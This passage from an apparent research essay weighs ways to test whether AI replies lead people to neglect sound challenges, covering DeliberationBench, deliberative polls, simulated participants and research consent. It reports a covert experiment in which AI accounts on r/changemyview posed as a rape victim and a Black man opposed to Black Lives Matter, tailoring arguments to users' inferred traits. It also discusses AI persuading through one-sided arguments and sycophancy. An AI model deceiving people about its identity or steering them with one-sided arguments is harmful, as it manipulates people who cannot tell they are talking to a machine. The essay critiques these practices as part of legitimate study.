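Simulations of individuals have similar problems. Pohl and colleagues had six models each imitate 391 British participants who had read online comments about basic income, penalty shootouts or weight-loss drugs. The models changed their opinions more often than the humans did, but by smaller amounts, and generally gave too many neutral answers. They did better when given each person's actual starting opinion. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found only slight agreement between eight models' reactions to real arguments and people's reactions. Simulated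 participants may still help researchers find confusing instructions before a pilot, but not estimate how many people drop a challenge.

### Disputes with no agreed answer

In some disputes, specialists can't say which challenges are sound. Whether a country should change its voting system, for example, depends partly on values and may never have an agreed answer. For questions like this, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares an AI's influence with that of deliberative polls.

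In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens give their opinions on an issue, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups, question competing experts and then give their opinions again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that people can accept this as a fair way to change minds even if they disagree about what the participants should conclude.

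One experiment used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. In it, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six AI models. Three quarters discussed some of the proposals, and the rest talked about travel. Among those who discussed the proposals, opinions tended on average to shift in the same direction as they had in the polls. The travel group showed no such pattern, so discussing the proposals seems to have caused the shift.

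One notable difference was that the polls had brought Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer on the political proposals, on an 11-point scale, whereas the AI conversations left the gap about the same. People's opinions also became slightly more spread out after talking to an AI, although the change wasn't significantly different from the one in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain this, but they didn't test it.

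There are several objections to using deliberative polls as a standard. The people who choose the experts and write the briefing materials may be biased. A different random sample of people might have changed their minds in a different way. Old polls can also become irrelevant, and Hewitt and colleagues left out subjects such as immigration because too much had changed. Finally, an AI might get a worse score for doing better than the poll, for example by supplying an important fact that the briefing omitted.

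Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that an AI could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments or by telling only one side of the story. This objection to their benchmark matters most for suppression, because average opinion could then match the poll even if nobody had examined any challenge. The benchmark also can't detect suppression in someone who ignores a sound challenge and keeps the same opinion.

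Deliberative polls could still help researchers choose challenges. They could record which objections people raised in the small groups and which ones changed minds even after opponents had replied. An objection that passed this test would arguably deserve consideration, even if nobody could prove it sound. Researchers could then test whether people examine it less after an AI reply. This would be weaker evidence than a test based on a settled scientific dispute, because bad arguments can also persuade a group.

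Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to use simulated users to screen new models and to run an experiment with humans only when the simulation flags an unusual result. That would save money, but if the simulation missed a problem, nobody would run the human experiment that could reveal it.

### Consent, and what happened on Reddit

People on the Reddit forum r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, so the forum seems ideal for studying challenges. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to argue with users there. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the accounts' 1,532 comments. Some came from models that had received guesses about the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the user's earlier posts. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed a personal identity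 or experience. It posed as a rape victim and as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) gives both sides. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Another critic, Sara Gilbert, asked whether people could still trust that they were arguing with humans.

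Ethical review didn't prevent any of this. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee wanted participants to be told as much as possible and the forum's rules to be followed, but its advice wasn't binding. The moderators' post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, adds that the researchers switched from the approved arguments based on values to personalized ones without consulting the committee. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but judged the risks minimal. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers later decided not to publish.

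The experiment was also scientifically weak. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* criticizes it for not controlling for other bots, trolls or deleted posts. The public data don't show which comments were personalized, so nobody else can tell whether personalization made a difference.

A study of suppression doesn't need this kind of secrecy. The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst explains in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that research participants are providing a service, so researchers have to inform them even about low risks. Researchers can't reveal that they are counting who opens the full case, but they can say that some of the material will be one-sided, that they will explain everything at the end and that anyone can then withdraw their data. Velez and colleagues' participants knew that they might encounter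 persuasive material. Such a warning may make people a little warier than they would be at home, but that is an acceptable drawback. The r/changemyview moderators have said they are happy to help researchers who ask first.

After the experiment, researchers should tell each participant whether the challenge was sound and, if so, what the AI reply failed to address. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes a debriefing that revealed the correct answers and whether the persuader was a human or an AI. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), participants also saw the instructions that the AI had received. Wardle and colleagues warn that a conversation can strengthen a false belief over several turns, so a short notice at the end may not be enough. They also point out that transcripts can identify people even without their names, which is a reason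 to give other researchers controlled access instead of posting everything online.

The follow-up makes debriefing harder. If participants learn the truth on the first day, the later survey will mostly measure how well the debriefing worked, but if they have to wait three weeks, some will believe something misleading until then. The best compromise is probably to use disputes that nobody will act on, which rules out current medical questions, and to ask people in advance to accept a delay. The researchers should also send the explanation to everyone who drops out, since they would otherwise never find out what was wrong with the reply.
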